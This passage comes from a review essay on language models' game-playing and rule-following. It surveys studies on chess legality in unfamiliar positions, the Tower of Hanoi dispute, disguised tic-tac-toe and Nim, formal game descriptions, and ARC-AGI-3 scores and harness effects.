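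That score can miss a model's mistakes. If one player chooses at random with equal probability, wins, draws and losses each have a probability of one third whatever the other player does, so a model could completely misidentify the other player's strategy and still get the odds right. Wang and Liu also record whether the model names the right strategies, which would reveal the error.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, gave models records of 100 to 1,000 rounds of play and asked them both to name the players' strategies and to continue the game. Some players drew each move from fixed probabilities. Others followed a rule, such as copying the opponent's last move or playing the move that would have beaten it. Even the shortest records contained enough evidence for a simple statistical program to identify every strategy, but the models made many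 errors, and longer records did not help them.

To separate applying a rule once from continuing to apply it, Wang and colleagues also gave the models the true record and asked for only the next move. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Next move right, all cases | Next move right, strategy correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, with reasoning | 93% | 97% |
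| GPT-5 | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, without reasoning | 52% | 67% |

Even when GPT-5-mini had named the right strategy, it got almost a third of the next moves wrong because it failed to apply that strategy. It was working from a correct record, so its own earlier mistakes cannot have caused these errors. The two stronger models could usually apply the strategy once, so some of their errors in longer continuations probably came from failing to keep applying it.

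In 42% of the cases where a model had the strategy wrong, the moves in its continuation still had almost exactly the right proportions of rock, paper and scissors. Counting moves alone would not have revealed the error.

### How errors compound

A small error rate on single decisions can make at least one error likely over a whole game. If a model makes each decision correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the probability that it makes *n* decisions without an error is *p*ⁿ. A model that is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of making 20 decisions without an error. At 99% accuracy, the chance is about 82% for 20 decisions and 37% for 100.

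Errors also compound within a single puzzle. A model that finds each move of a five-move puzzle half the time will solve about 3% of such puzzles, and improving to 60% per move raises that to only about 8%. Lesort and colleagues saw this pattern in the harder puzzles, where the new prompts improved accuracy on most individual moves but produced few additional complete solutions.

The formula gives the chance of a flawless game, which can differ from the chance of winning. A Mastermind player can recover from a wrong guess. In chess, a mistake matters only if the opponent exploits it, so a model can blunder repeatedly against a random player and still win. Errors are also not always independent, since a model that gets a rule wrong will tend to fail whenever that rule matters.

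In the rock-paper-scissors continuations, errors hardly accumulated. Wang and colleagues found that how well a model followed the rule was mostly settled early and stayed fairly stable over 1,000 rounds. The simplest rules depend only on the previous round, so a model that makes a wrong move can follow the rule again on the next one. Rules that depended on the last two rounds were harder. The best model still recognised them but was much less likely to follow them without a mistake.

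### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs of different sizes stands on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, while the method stays the same.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), researchers at Apple, used this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The models had to write out the complete list of moves without seeing the board between moves. Reasoning models did well with a few discs, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of discs grew. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although the length limit allowed more. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' ability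 to reason.

A constant error rate would produce a similar collapse. These are the chances of a flawless solution if every move has the same chance of being right:

| Accuracy per move | 5 discs (31 moves) | 7 discs (127 moves) | 10 discs (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

Shojaee and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first error with ten discs often came at around move 100, which is roughly what 99% accuracy per move would produce. When they put the method for solving the puzzle into the prompt, the models failed at about the same point, which they saw as further evidence of weak reasoning. But since the models had been given the method, their difficulty was in carrying it out rather than finding it.

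Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the models' failures to the test. The reply, which credited the AI model Claude Opus as co-author, noted that models sometimes stopped on purpose, writing that the list was getting too long. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, they gave a correct one for 15 discs. Lawsen later wrote that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. The output limit is also a weaker explanation than it seems, because at about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a list for ten discs takes some 10,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The program is weak evidence of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and a model could recall the solution.

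Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for intermediate results. Reasoning models with these tools outperformed models without reasoning training at every level of difficulty. The tools take over the long, repetitive part of the task, so this result is consistent with models failing at execution when they work without tools. But it measures the models and tools together, so it doesn't show how far the models could get alone.

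*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested the output limit more directly by asking for a few moves at a time. Models still began to fail at around eight discs, so the length of the answers was not the only problem.

Failures on the river-crossing puzzle in the original study are harder to explain by accumulated slips. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left together. Lawsen noted that the versions with six or more pairs were impossible to solve. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the three-pair version, which takes just 11 moves, while it handled the 31 moves of the five-disc tower almost perfectly. A model that reliable per move should have managed 11 moves easily. It seems not to have found the solution, perhaps because the puzzle is much rarer in training data.

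For the Tower of Hanoi, the clearest evidence comes from a system that corrects errors as it goes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) gave a small model the solution method and the current position, and asked for one move. They repeated the question until one answer led by several votes, then updated the position and continued. The system solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. The model was able to find each move, but it needed the voting and position updates to be reliable over a long sequence. Because the prompt included the method, the result does not show that the model could have worked it out.

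## Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A model tested on a fixed position doesn't choose the earlier moves, but it may still recall a good move if the position is famous. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) discusses a position from the Ruy López, a chess opening with centuries of published analysis. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both chose a standard pawn move known as the Morphy Defence. They may have calculated that the move was good, or they may have remembered it from reading about chess. A program that picks legal moves at random did better by happening to choose the move Stockfish rated highest, so a single position is weak evidence of either calculation or recall.

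### Three groups of chess positions

Companies rarely publish the training data for their commercial models, so Pleiss and colleagues estimated how familiar a position was from how it came about. They collected 500 positions of each of three kinds: common openings, random-move positions and random placements. Each common opening occurs at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the random-move positions, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal start and discarded any position found in the database. These boards look disordered but still have nearly all their pieces. For the random placements, the program put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares and rejected illegal positions.

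Each model received the position as a FEN string, a line of text that describes the board row by row, and had to name the best move and give a reason in at most three sentences. Pleiss and colleagues scored the moves by centipawn loss, which is essentially the regret that Lesort and colleagues measured, but capped at 1,000 per move so that a few very bad moves do not dominate the average. A move that takes a player from half a pawn ahead (+50) to a pawn and a half behind (−150) loses 200 centipawns. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000.

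The baseline is a player that chooses legal moves at random, so it never incurs the penalty for an illegal move. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning all had a higher average loss than the random player in every group, except for GPT-5 in the openings. Counting only legal moves, GPT-5 lost about 26 centipawns per move in the openings, a quarter of the random player's loss. In the random placements, none of the three models had a lower loss than the random player, even counting only legal moves.

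Two newer models, both at their lowest reasoning settings, show the same pattern:

| | Common openings | Random-move positions | Random placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |

Claude's 72% rate of illegal moves on random placements needs correcting because it counts replies that were cut off before they gave a legal move. Pleiss and colleagues limited Claude's replies to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of the 500 replies hit the limit because Claude had started to work through the position in writing, against instructions. Among the 300 complete replies, the rate was 54.3%, so more than half of Claude's 360 "illegal moves" were unfinished answers. The complete replies may come from easier positions,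 so 54.3% isn't an estimate of Claude's rate without the limit.

### Why illegal moves are the stronger evidence

A high centipawn loss can mean that a position is hard rather than unfamiliar. The engine Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing itself and never saw a human game, had an average loss of about 4 centipawns in its best group of positions and 54 in its worst. The best group was probably the openings and the worst the random placements. If so, its loss grew about fourteenfold between them, compared with about sixteenfold for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Random placements are often lopsided and full of pieces under attack, so one careless move can lose a queen. They may also be unfamiliar to the engine, but its results make it hard to attribute all of GPT-5's increase to not remembering human games.

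The rules are the same in every position, and checking a move against them takes a short, fixed procedure. Someone who knows how a bishop moves may need more time on an unfamiliar board but should still move it correctly. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which people looked for double checks on boards that showed the pieces as letters instead of the usual symbols. People were slower with letters but still made errors less than 1% of the time. However, that experiment changed the notation rather than the positions, and Pleiss and colleagues report no results for people on the 1,500 boards in their own study.

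A model can play legal moves in the openings by remembering moves from real games that reached the same positions, so a low rate of illegal moves there is not evidence that it knows the rules. Only unfamiliar positions test whether it can work out which moves are legal.

Even so, legality is harder to judge in the random placements than in the openings. The player to move is in check in 54% of the random placements, compared with 0.4% of the openings, and must get out of check, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. In one example, White's only good move was to step out of check with the king, but GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured with a knight and left the king in check. With moderate reasoning, almost all of GPT-5's remaining illegal moves came when it was in check. It made illegal moves in 22% of the random placements where it was in check and in less than 1% of the others.

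Check cannot explain the whole pattern. When positions with a check are excluded, GPT-4o still made illegal moves in 33% of the random-move positions and 52% of the random placements. Check is also rare in the openings and the random-move positions, yet between those two groups Gemini's illegal moves rose from 1 to 41 out of 500, and Claude's from 11 to 85. This comparison between openings and random-move positions is the cleanest in the study, because the boards in both groups have nearly all their pieces and differ mainly in how ordinary they look.

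### Whether written reasoning amplifies memory

Pleiss and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. It lost about 12 centipawns per move in the openings and 299 in the random placements. They conclude that written reasoning currently acts mainly as an "amplifier of memorization" and does little to help a model generalise. Their argument rests on how much the reasoning helped in each group. Some of the figures below follow from the percentages they report:

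| GPT-5 | Common openings | Random-move positions | Random placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| Average loss, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |
| Reduction in centipawns | 40 | 420 | 547 |
| Reduction in per cent | 77% | 85% | 65% |
| Tokens per position, moderate reasoning | 3,400 | 11,800 | 17,000 |
| Reduction per 1,000 tokens | 22.5% | 7.2% | 3.8% |

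Measured in centipawns, reasoning helped most in the random placements. Measured as a percentage, it helped least there and most in the random-move positions, which were not in the database. If reasoning mainly amplified memory, it should have helped most in the openings.

The percentage reduction in loss per 1,000 tokens falls steadily as positions become less familiar. Pleiss and colleagues give this a lot of weight, but the number of tokens the model used made the fall unavoidable. No model can reduce its loss by more than 100%, so even perfect play in the random placements would have scored only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, far below the openings. Measured in centipawns saved per 1,000 tokens, the openings come last instead of first, with about 12, compared with 36 in the random-move positions and 32 in the random placements. GPT-5 used more tokens when it had less to remember, as one would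 expect of a player who has to calculate.

Illegal moves are again more informative. Each model wrote its move in two notations, and Pleiss and colleagues give a full breakdown by group for the second. In that notation, moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's illegal moves from 3% to none in the openings, from 21% to none in the random-move positions, and from 65% to 12% in the random placements. A program had just generated the random boards, so it is hard to see which memories reasoning could have amplified. The results fit better with the explanation that reasoning helps a model apply rules it already knows, though not reliably.

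Pleiss and colleagues also report that progress between generations is slowing, especially in unfamiliar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% in the openings but only 6% in the random placements. Raising GPT-5's reasoning from minimal to moderate reduced the loss in the random placements by 65%, far more than either new generation had.

It is unknown how current models would do. The study tested GPT-5 only up to moderate reasoning effort, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 only at their lowest settings. It includes no model released after February 2026 and leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol, which both reached ratings above 2000 in whole games at high reasoning effort.

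### The same position in another form

A tester can change how a position looks while keeping its difficulty constant. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did this by rotating pawnless chess positions by 180 degrees. Pawns are the only pieces that move in a fixed direction, so without pawns or castling, the rotated position is the same problem. Six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, evaluated 500 positions before and after the rotation. Five of the six ran without reasoning.

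The best model scored the two versions within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight, in only 10.6% of the pairs. The prompt told the models to leave the score empty if a position was illegal. The six models together did so for 355 of the 3,000 original positions and 1,367 of the turned ones. In 818 of those cases, the responses reported that one side had more than one king, though every board had exactly one of each colour.

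These models misread the board. In 444 of the 500 turned positions, the white king stood on one of the two rows farthest from White's side, where a white king seldom goes. Reflecting a board from left to right, which keeps every piece in its row, reduced consistency much less. The three most consistent models gave matching scores for 71% to 76% of the pairs of original and reflected boards. However, the reflected boards had pawns, unlike the turned ones, so the two sets are not strictly comparable.

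The illegal moves in random placements may have the same cause. A model that gets a rook's position wrong can apply the rules perfectly and still make an illegal move. A tester could check for this by asking the model where the pieces are. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) included such a check in an early test of unfamiliar chess. The test swapped the starting positions of the bishops and knights, and the model had to judge whether short openings were legal. Separate questions about where those pieces stood showed whether it had understood the new set-up. Every opening was legal under exactly one of the two set-ups, so a model that relied on the ordinary set-up would have got every answer wrong.

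### Models trained only on chess

Unfamiliar boards do not have to cause illegal moves. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model with 270 million parameters on about half a billion positions, each paired with Stockfish's best move. They could control what the model had seen, so they removed every position that can arise only when a pawn has been promoted, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the model on those positions and on stranger ones:

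| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 71% |
| Puzzles with impossible material before promotion | 99.6% | 68% |
| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one kind | 97% | 30% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96% | 23% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90% | 2% |

Move quality fell sharply on the strangest boards, but the share of legal moves hardly changed. Quality fell partly because puzzles are harder, with one clearly best move where a starting position has several good ones. Even in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, 96% of the model's moves were legal. The model won 107 of its 500 games against weakened versions of a chess engine.

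This is good evidence that a network can learn the rules of chess from examples and apply them to new boards. The general-purpose models in the other two studies have the same basic architecture, so the architecture alone doesn't explain their illegal moves. Chess was a tiny part of their training, and they may never have needed to read a FEN string accurately. The boards with many knights were also easier in one respect than the random placements, because the opposing king had no pieces to defend it and could hardly give check.

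Specialised training can also produce skills that are narrower than they look. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, only on positions and their best moves. The best version found the right move in 85% of positions from 300 checkmate puzzles, compared with 28% for ChessGPT, a model more than a hundred times larger that had learned from chess games, websites and commentary. On a wider range of puzzles, KinGPT chose the right first move about 70% of the time, compared with about 54% for C1-4B, a chess model that writes out its reasoning, though the two were tested on different samples.

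KinGPT solves chess puzzles but can't discuss chess or do anything else, so high puzzle scores do not require a broad understanding of the game, though the larger models may still have one. Tang kept the test positions out of KinGPT's training data, but trained it on 13 million puzzles from the same website, where patterns such as a checkmate on the back row recur often.

Tang calls these experiments brittleness tests, but they do not alter the positions. They vary the training data, the prompt and the number of tries:

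- A version of KinGPT trained on positions from Stockfish's games instead of puzzles found only 2% of the right moves and produced a legal move only 28% of the time. It had also seen just 55,000 positions, so the small amount of data may matter as much as the kind.
- Telling ChessGPT how many moves it needed for checkmate raised its accuracy from 28% to 31%. ChessGPT's developers had reported a jump from 27% to 71% from the same sort of hint. Tang suspects that the difference comes from the wording of the prompt or from harder puzzles.
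- Ten tries per position raised ChessGPT's accuracy from 28% to 59%.

Tang also had a program check each move by RedPajama, a general model, and list the legal alternatives after a mistake. With up to ten tries, RedPajama's accuracy rose from 1% to 21%. A player who knew nothing about chess could do as well by picking from the list, because nine different picks from about 35 legal moves would include the one correct move about a quarter of the time. The improvement is therefore evidence that the checking program works, but not that RedPajama can use its advice.

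### Games written as formal rules

Testers cannot be sure what a model remembers about chess, but they can reduce the problem by supplying all the rules and changing every name in them. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) used 35 games written in the Game Description Language, a notation developed for programs that can play any game from its rules. The games include chess, checkers and versions of Pac-Man and Snake.

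A game description consists of facts and rules. In Pac-Man, one fact might be that Pac-Man is at column 5, row 3. In tic-tac-toe, one rule is that a column is complete if the same symbol is in all three of its rows. After every move, the rules must produce every fact about the new position, including those that have not changed, and any fact they do not produce is false. A simulator can therefore compute the exact answer to compare with the model's.

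Świechowski and colleagues did not ask the models to play well. In one task, the model got a position and a move and had to write out the next position. In another, it had to list every legal move. In a third, it got only the rules and a sequence of moves, and had to give the position at the end. The table shows how often the whole answer was exactly right, on average over the 35 games:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
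|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next position, current one supplied | 96% | 84% | 81% | 31% |
| All legal moves | 84% | 69% | 71% | 14% |
| 1 move from the start | 86% | 68% | 35% | 13% |
| 5 moves from the start | 73% | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| 10 moves from the start | 70% | 51% | 35% | 1% |

Listing all legal moves was harder than applying a given one. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right next position 85% of the time but a complete and correct list of legal moves only 15% of the time. One missing move makes the whole list wrong, so listing every legal move is a much stricter test than naming one.

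When the sequence grew from one move to ten, the accuracy of the two Gemini models fell by 16 and 17 percentage points, while that of GPT-OSS did not fall. GPT-OSS's accuracy had already dropped from 81% to 35% when it had to work out the starting position itself, so most of its errors had little to do with the length of the sequence. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors also had little to do with length. In a game called battlebrushes, it was right 5% of the time after two moves and 90% after ten. Świechowski and colleagues found that its answers in this game often contained all the correct facts but had the wrong brackets.

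They then repeated the five-move task with scrambled names. Only the names changed, so the logic was exactly as hard as before:

| Names in the rules, 5 moves | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 59% | 39% | 13% |
| Random strings ("AoinIj6") | 64% | 41% | 8% | 6% |
| Numbered terms ("term12") | 58% | 43% | 8% | 1% |
| Unrelated words ("openvessel") | 52% | 31% | 1% | 0% |

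Świechowski and colleagues call the overall effect of renaming mild. When random strings replaced the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop in accuracy was small enough to be chance, and it still got nearly two-thirds of the answers exactly right. With no meaningful names to guide it, it must have been following the rules in most of those cases. But GPT-OSS lost about four-fifths or more of its correct answers, whichever names replaced the originals. The effect was larger for longer sequences. With numbered terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 9 points lower after one move and 18 points lower after ten.

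Scrambling does not isolate recall perfectly. Numbered terms are easy to mix up and random strings are awkward to copy, so the models may have lost some accuracy for reasons unrelated to memory. A model might also recognise chess from the structure of its rules. But strange text was not the only problem, since ordinary words should have been the easiest replacement and were the hardest for all four models. The meanings of the words seem to have interfered with the models' use of the rules.

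Familiar names can interfere too. In a small version of checkers, the starting position lists both the black and the white squares, but the rules carry only the black ones forward, so the white ones should disappear after the first move. Models often kept them, as a real board would. This is probably why Gemini 2.5 Pro never gave the right position one to seven moves from the start, although it always gave the right next position when it had the current one. In a trading game called farmers, a mistake in the rules made goods disappear when a player bought something else. Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the mistake when asked about it directly, but in the test it corrected the rules without saying so and gave the wrong answer.

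## Disguised games and new games

Scrambling the names in a game's formal rules made some models lose most of their correct answers on fixed game states, but the test only required them to apply the rules, not to play well. Testers can also try to prevent a model from relying on memory while it plays a whole game, by disguising a famous game or using an unpublished one.

### Tic-tac-toe and Nim against a perfect opponent

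Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, first measured how well nine models play two famous games, tic-tac-toe and Nim, without a disguise. Each model played 100 games of each against a program that never makes a mistake, and moved first in half of them. The score is per-move optimality, the share of moves that a perfect player could also have chosen. It excludes positions where every legal move is equally good, such as the opening move in tic-tac-toe, where all nine squares lead to a draw with perfect play. The reply to a corner opening counts because only the centre square avoids a loss.

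Only about two moves per game of tic-tac-toe counted, and a perfect opponent wins after any mistake on them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose well on 96% of the counted moves and still lost nine of its 100 games. GPT-5 nano, the weakest model, chose well on 88%, lost 22 games and forfeited two. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100. Most of these models were therefore not using anything like Block's look-up table.

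GPT-5 mini also played better with more reasoning, with its optimality rising from 76% at low reasoning effort to 92% at high effort. Extra reasoning doesn't add to what the model has memorized, so at least part of its play must come from analyzing the position, even if that only means checking a memorized move.

In Nim, players take turns removing any number of stones from one pile, and in this version whoever takes the last stone loses. The piles start with 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones. In binary these are 001, 011, 101 and 111, and each of the three columns contains an even number of ones. A player who has to move from such a position loses against perfect play, unless every remaining pile has one stone. The second player can therefore always win, and the best possible result over 100 games is 50 wins. Six of the nine models won 50, while GPT-5 nano won 44, GPT-OSS 47 and GPT-5 mini 49.

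Rada and Lisý think Nim is easier for models because a short formula solves it. A model may well have learned the formula in training, but it still has to do the arithmetic in each new position.

### Tic-tac-toe with numbers

The main disguise turns tic-tac-toe into a game without a board. Two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The connection becomes visible when the numbers are in a magic square:

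| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

In a 3×3 magic square of the numbers 1 to 9, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three different numbers from 1 to 9 do. Claiming a number is therefore the same as marking its square in tic-tac-toe, and claiming three numbers that add up to 15 is the same as getting three in a row.

Suppose the first player takes 5 and the second takes 7. The first player takes 2 and threatens to complete 2 + 5 + 8, so the second must take 8. The first player then takes 4, and can now win with either 6 (4 + 5 + 6) or 9 (2 + 4 + 9). The second player can take only one of them and loses. On the tic-tac-toe board, the first player took the centre and two corners, and the second player's mistake was to answer the centre with an edge. A player who knows to avoid this mistake in tic-tac-toe could avoid it here too, but only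 after working out that 7 is an edge.

Rada and Lisý also used a shifted form, in which every number is 5 higher. Players choose numbers from 6 to 14, and the target sum for a winning set of three rises from 15 to 30. In the story form, players try to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps, and each jump length from 1 to 9 can be claimed only once. A milder disguise keeps the board but leaves out the game's name and replaces X and O with B and W.

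Each cell below shows per-move optimality, followed by the share of moves for which a summary of the model's written reasoning named tic-tac-toe.

| Model | Standard | Numbers | Shifted | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88% | 89% / 93% | 79% / 42% | 84% / 48% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90% | 90% / 95% | 78% / 54% | 84% / 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96% | 99% / 92% | 99% / 26% | 70% / 19% |
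| Qwen 3.5 122B | 95% | 100% / 99.6% | 99% / 63% | 72% / 44% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 97% / 59% | 97% / 58% | 95% / 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 100% / 83% | 99.5% / 41% | 100% / 76% |
| GLM-5.2 | 96% | 100% / 91% | 94% / 28% | 96% / 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 100% / 58% | 99.5% / 44% | 99% / 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 83% | 100% / 98% |

The nine models averaged 95% optimality in the standard game, 97% with numbers, 94% in the shifted form and 89% in the story. Replacing the symbols made no difference on average. Rada and Lisý conclude that performance is largely unchanged.

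That is fair as an average, but four models scored clearly lower in one form. GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS each dropped about ten points in the shifted form, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 dropped more than 20 in the story. With about two counted moves per game, a model with an optimality of 70% loses more than half its games to a perfect opponent. In the standard game, Gemini and Qwen had both lost ten games or fewer.

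The disguised Nim games gave similar results. In one, players dim light bulbs instead of removing stones. In the hardest, players add stones until the piles reach fixed sizes. On that version, GPT-OSS fell from 98% to 92%, the largest drop, while the three strongest models stayed above 99%.

### Whether recognising the game matters

A model that recognises the river story as tic-tac-toe can still use what it memorised about tic-tac-toe, which the disguise is meant to prevent. The number game is also a poor disguise because magic squares are a famous puzzle. The recognition rates are lower bounds, since a model can recognise a game without naming it, and its written reasoning does not always reliably show how it chose its move.

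Rada and Lisý concede that the disguises do not cleanly separate reasoning from recall, but argue that if the mistakes came from faulty memories, models should play worse when they fail to recognise the game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its summaries in the shifted form, yet it chose well on 99% of the counted moves. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named Nim less often in the version where players add stones, and still played almost perfectly.

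The answer works for the shifted form but not for the story. In the story, the two models that named tic-tac-toe least often, Flash Lite and Qwen, also played worst, and the one that named it most often, Gemini 3.1 Pro, played perfectly. Recognizing the game may have helped the models recall strategy, or the weaker models may have misunderstood the story, which would hurt both recognition and play. Comparing the same model's moves when it does and doesn't recognize the game would help separate these explanations.

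All nine models wrote more as the game was disguised more heavily. GPT-5.4 produced about 800 tokens per move in the standard game and 3,600 in the story. So even if a model uses remembered strategy, it has to do a lot of work to apply it. The experiment is good evidence that the stronger models don't depend on the familiar wording of tic-tac-toe, but weak evidence that they could play as well without ever having read about the game.

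### Connect Four

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and try to line up four. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 play the game against Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many random continuations and favours the moves that turn out well. The program ran 5,000 simulations per move, which makes it strong but not perfect.

All three models won every game against a random player, so they knew the rules, but they won none of their other games. In those games they made 10.3 moves on average before losing, and GLM-5.2 made only about six. With perfect play by both sides, the first player wins on the 41st move, counting both players' moves.

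Each model played only ten games against each opponent, so a model that won none could still have a true win rate of up to about 28%. The pattern across all 30 games is stronger evidence that these models were much weaker than the program. But the program examines thousands of continuations per move, so losing to it does not mean a model has no strategy. Rada and Lisý did not test a disguised version, so the losses provide little evidence about recall.

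### Games with unknown rules

A disguised game keeps the strategy of the original, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 games that the foundation's own studio invented for testing AI. The foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026. Each game has several levels that build on each other, and nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, with no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them had finished on their first attempt.

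The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. A model that takes *a* actions on a level with a baseline of *h* scores (*h*/*a*)². It scores 25% if it takes twice as many actions as the baseline, and 1% if it takes ten times as many. A ratio above 1.15 receives no further credit. Each level is weighted by its number, so level six counts six times as much as level one. In a game with six levels, a model that finishes only the first three, each in the baseline number of actions, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. If it takes twice as many actions on each, it scores 7%.

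This makes it hard to score well through luck or repeated tries. Apart from the easy opening levels, the designers also rejected any level that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts. But the score counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason at any length, or simulate a thousand moves in a program, without losing points.

At release, the best model scored half a per cent. Eight months later, one scored 100%. These figures are from *ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *Results*:

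| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

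Smaller models can still do badly. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% in November.

Official scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which the foundation does not publish but sends to models on the companies' servers, so the high scores are unlikely to come from remembered moves. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models had probably trained on many puzzles like those in the two earlier ARC benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended it. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for instance, used those benchmarks' colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The new scores are strong evidence that models can work out the rules of a particular game they have never seen, but weaker evidence that they could do so in a completely unfamiliar kind of game.

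### What the scaffold contributed

The jump from 7.78% to 99.95% overstates the difference between the two OpenAI models, because they ran in different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower score, for GPT-5.6 Sol, came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, and the higher one from its Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of dropping them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the same model in both:

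| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW concludes that scaffolding mattered more than reasoning. But the adapter has no knowledge of the games and does not plan moves. It lets the model reuse its earlier work, so a low score in the Standard harness partly measures how well a model takes notes. The same problem may have affected o3-mini in Mastermind, if its reasoning disappeared between guesses.

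OpenAI had already raised this objection about GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the company ran the model in its own setup, which retained the model's reasoning, and reported a higher score than Claude Opus 5's. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup to keep comparisons between companies fair. It now publishes scores for both setups.

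Some scaffolds raise scores much more. Furgale, Klingler and colleagues (2026) report in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* that, on the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% alone and 85.1% inside their scaffold, where it completed 170 levels. They caution that the comparison is only indicative because the two tests had different budgets.

Their scaffold lets the model write and run Python code. A page of instructions tells it to turn each game into a small simulator, in four steps:

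1. Write a function that reduces the grid to the few facts that matter, such as where the player is.
2. Write a second function that predicts how an action will change those facts.
3. Compare each prediction with what actually happens, and correct the code when they differ.
4. Once the predictions are reliable, search for a winning plan in the simulator and carry it out in the game.

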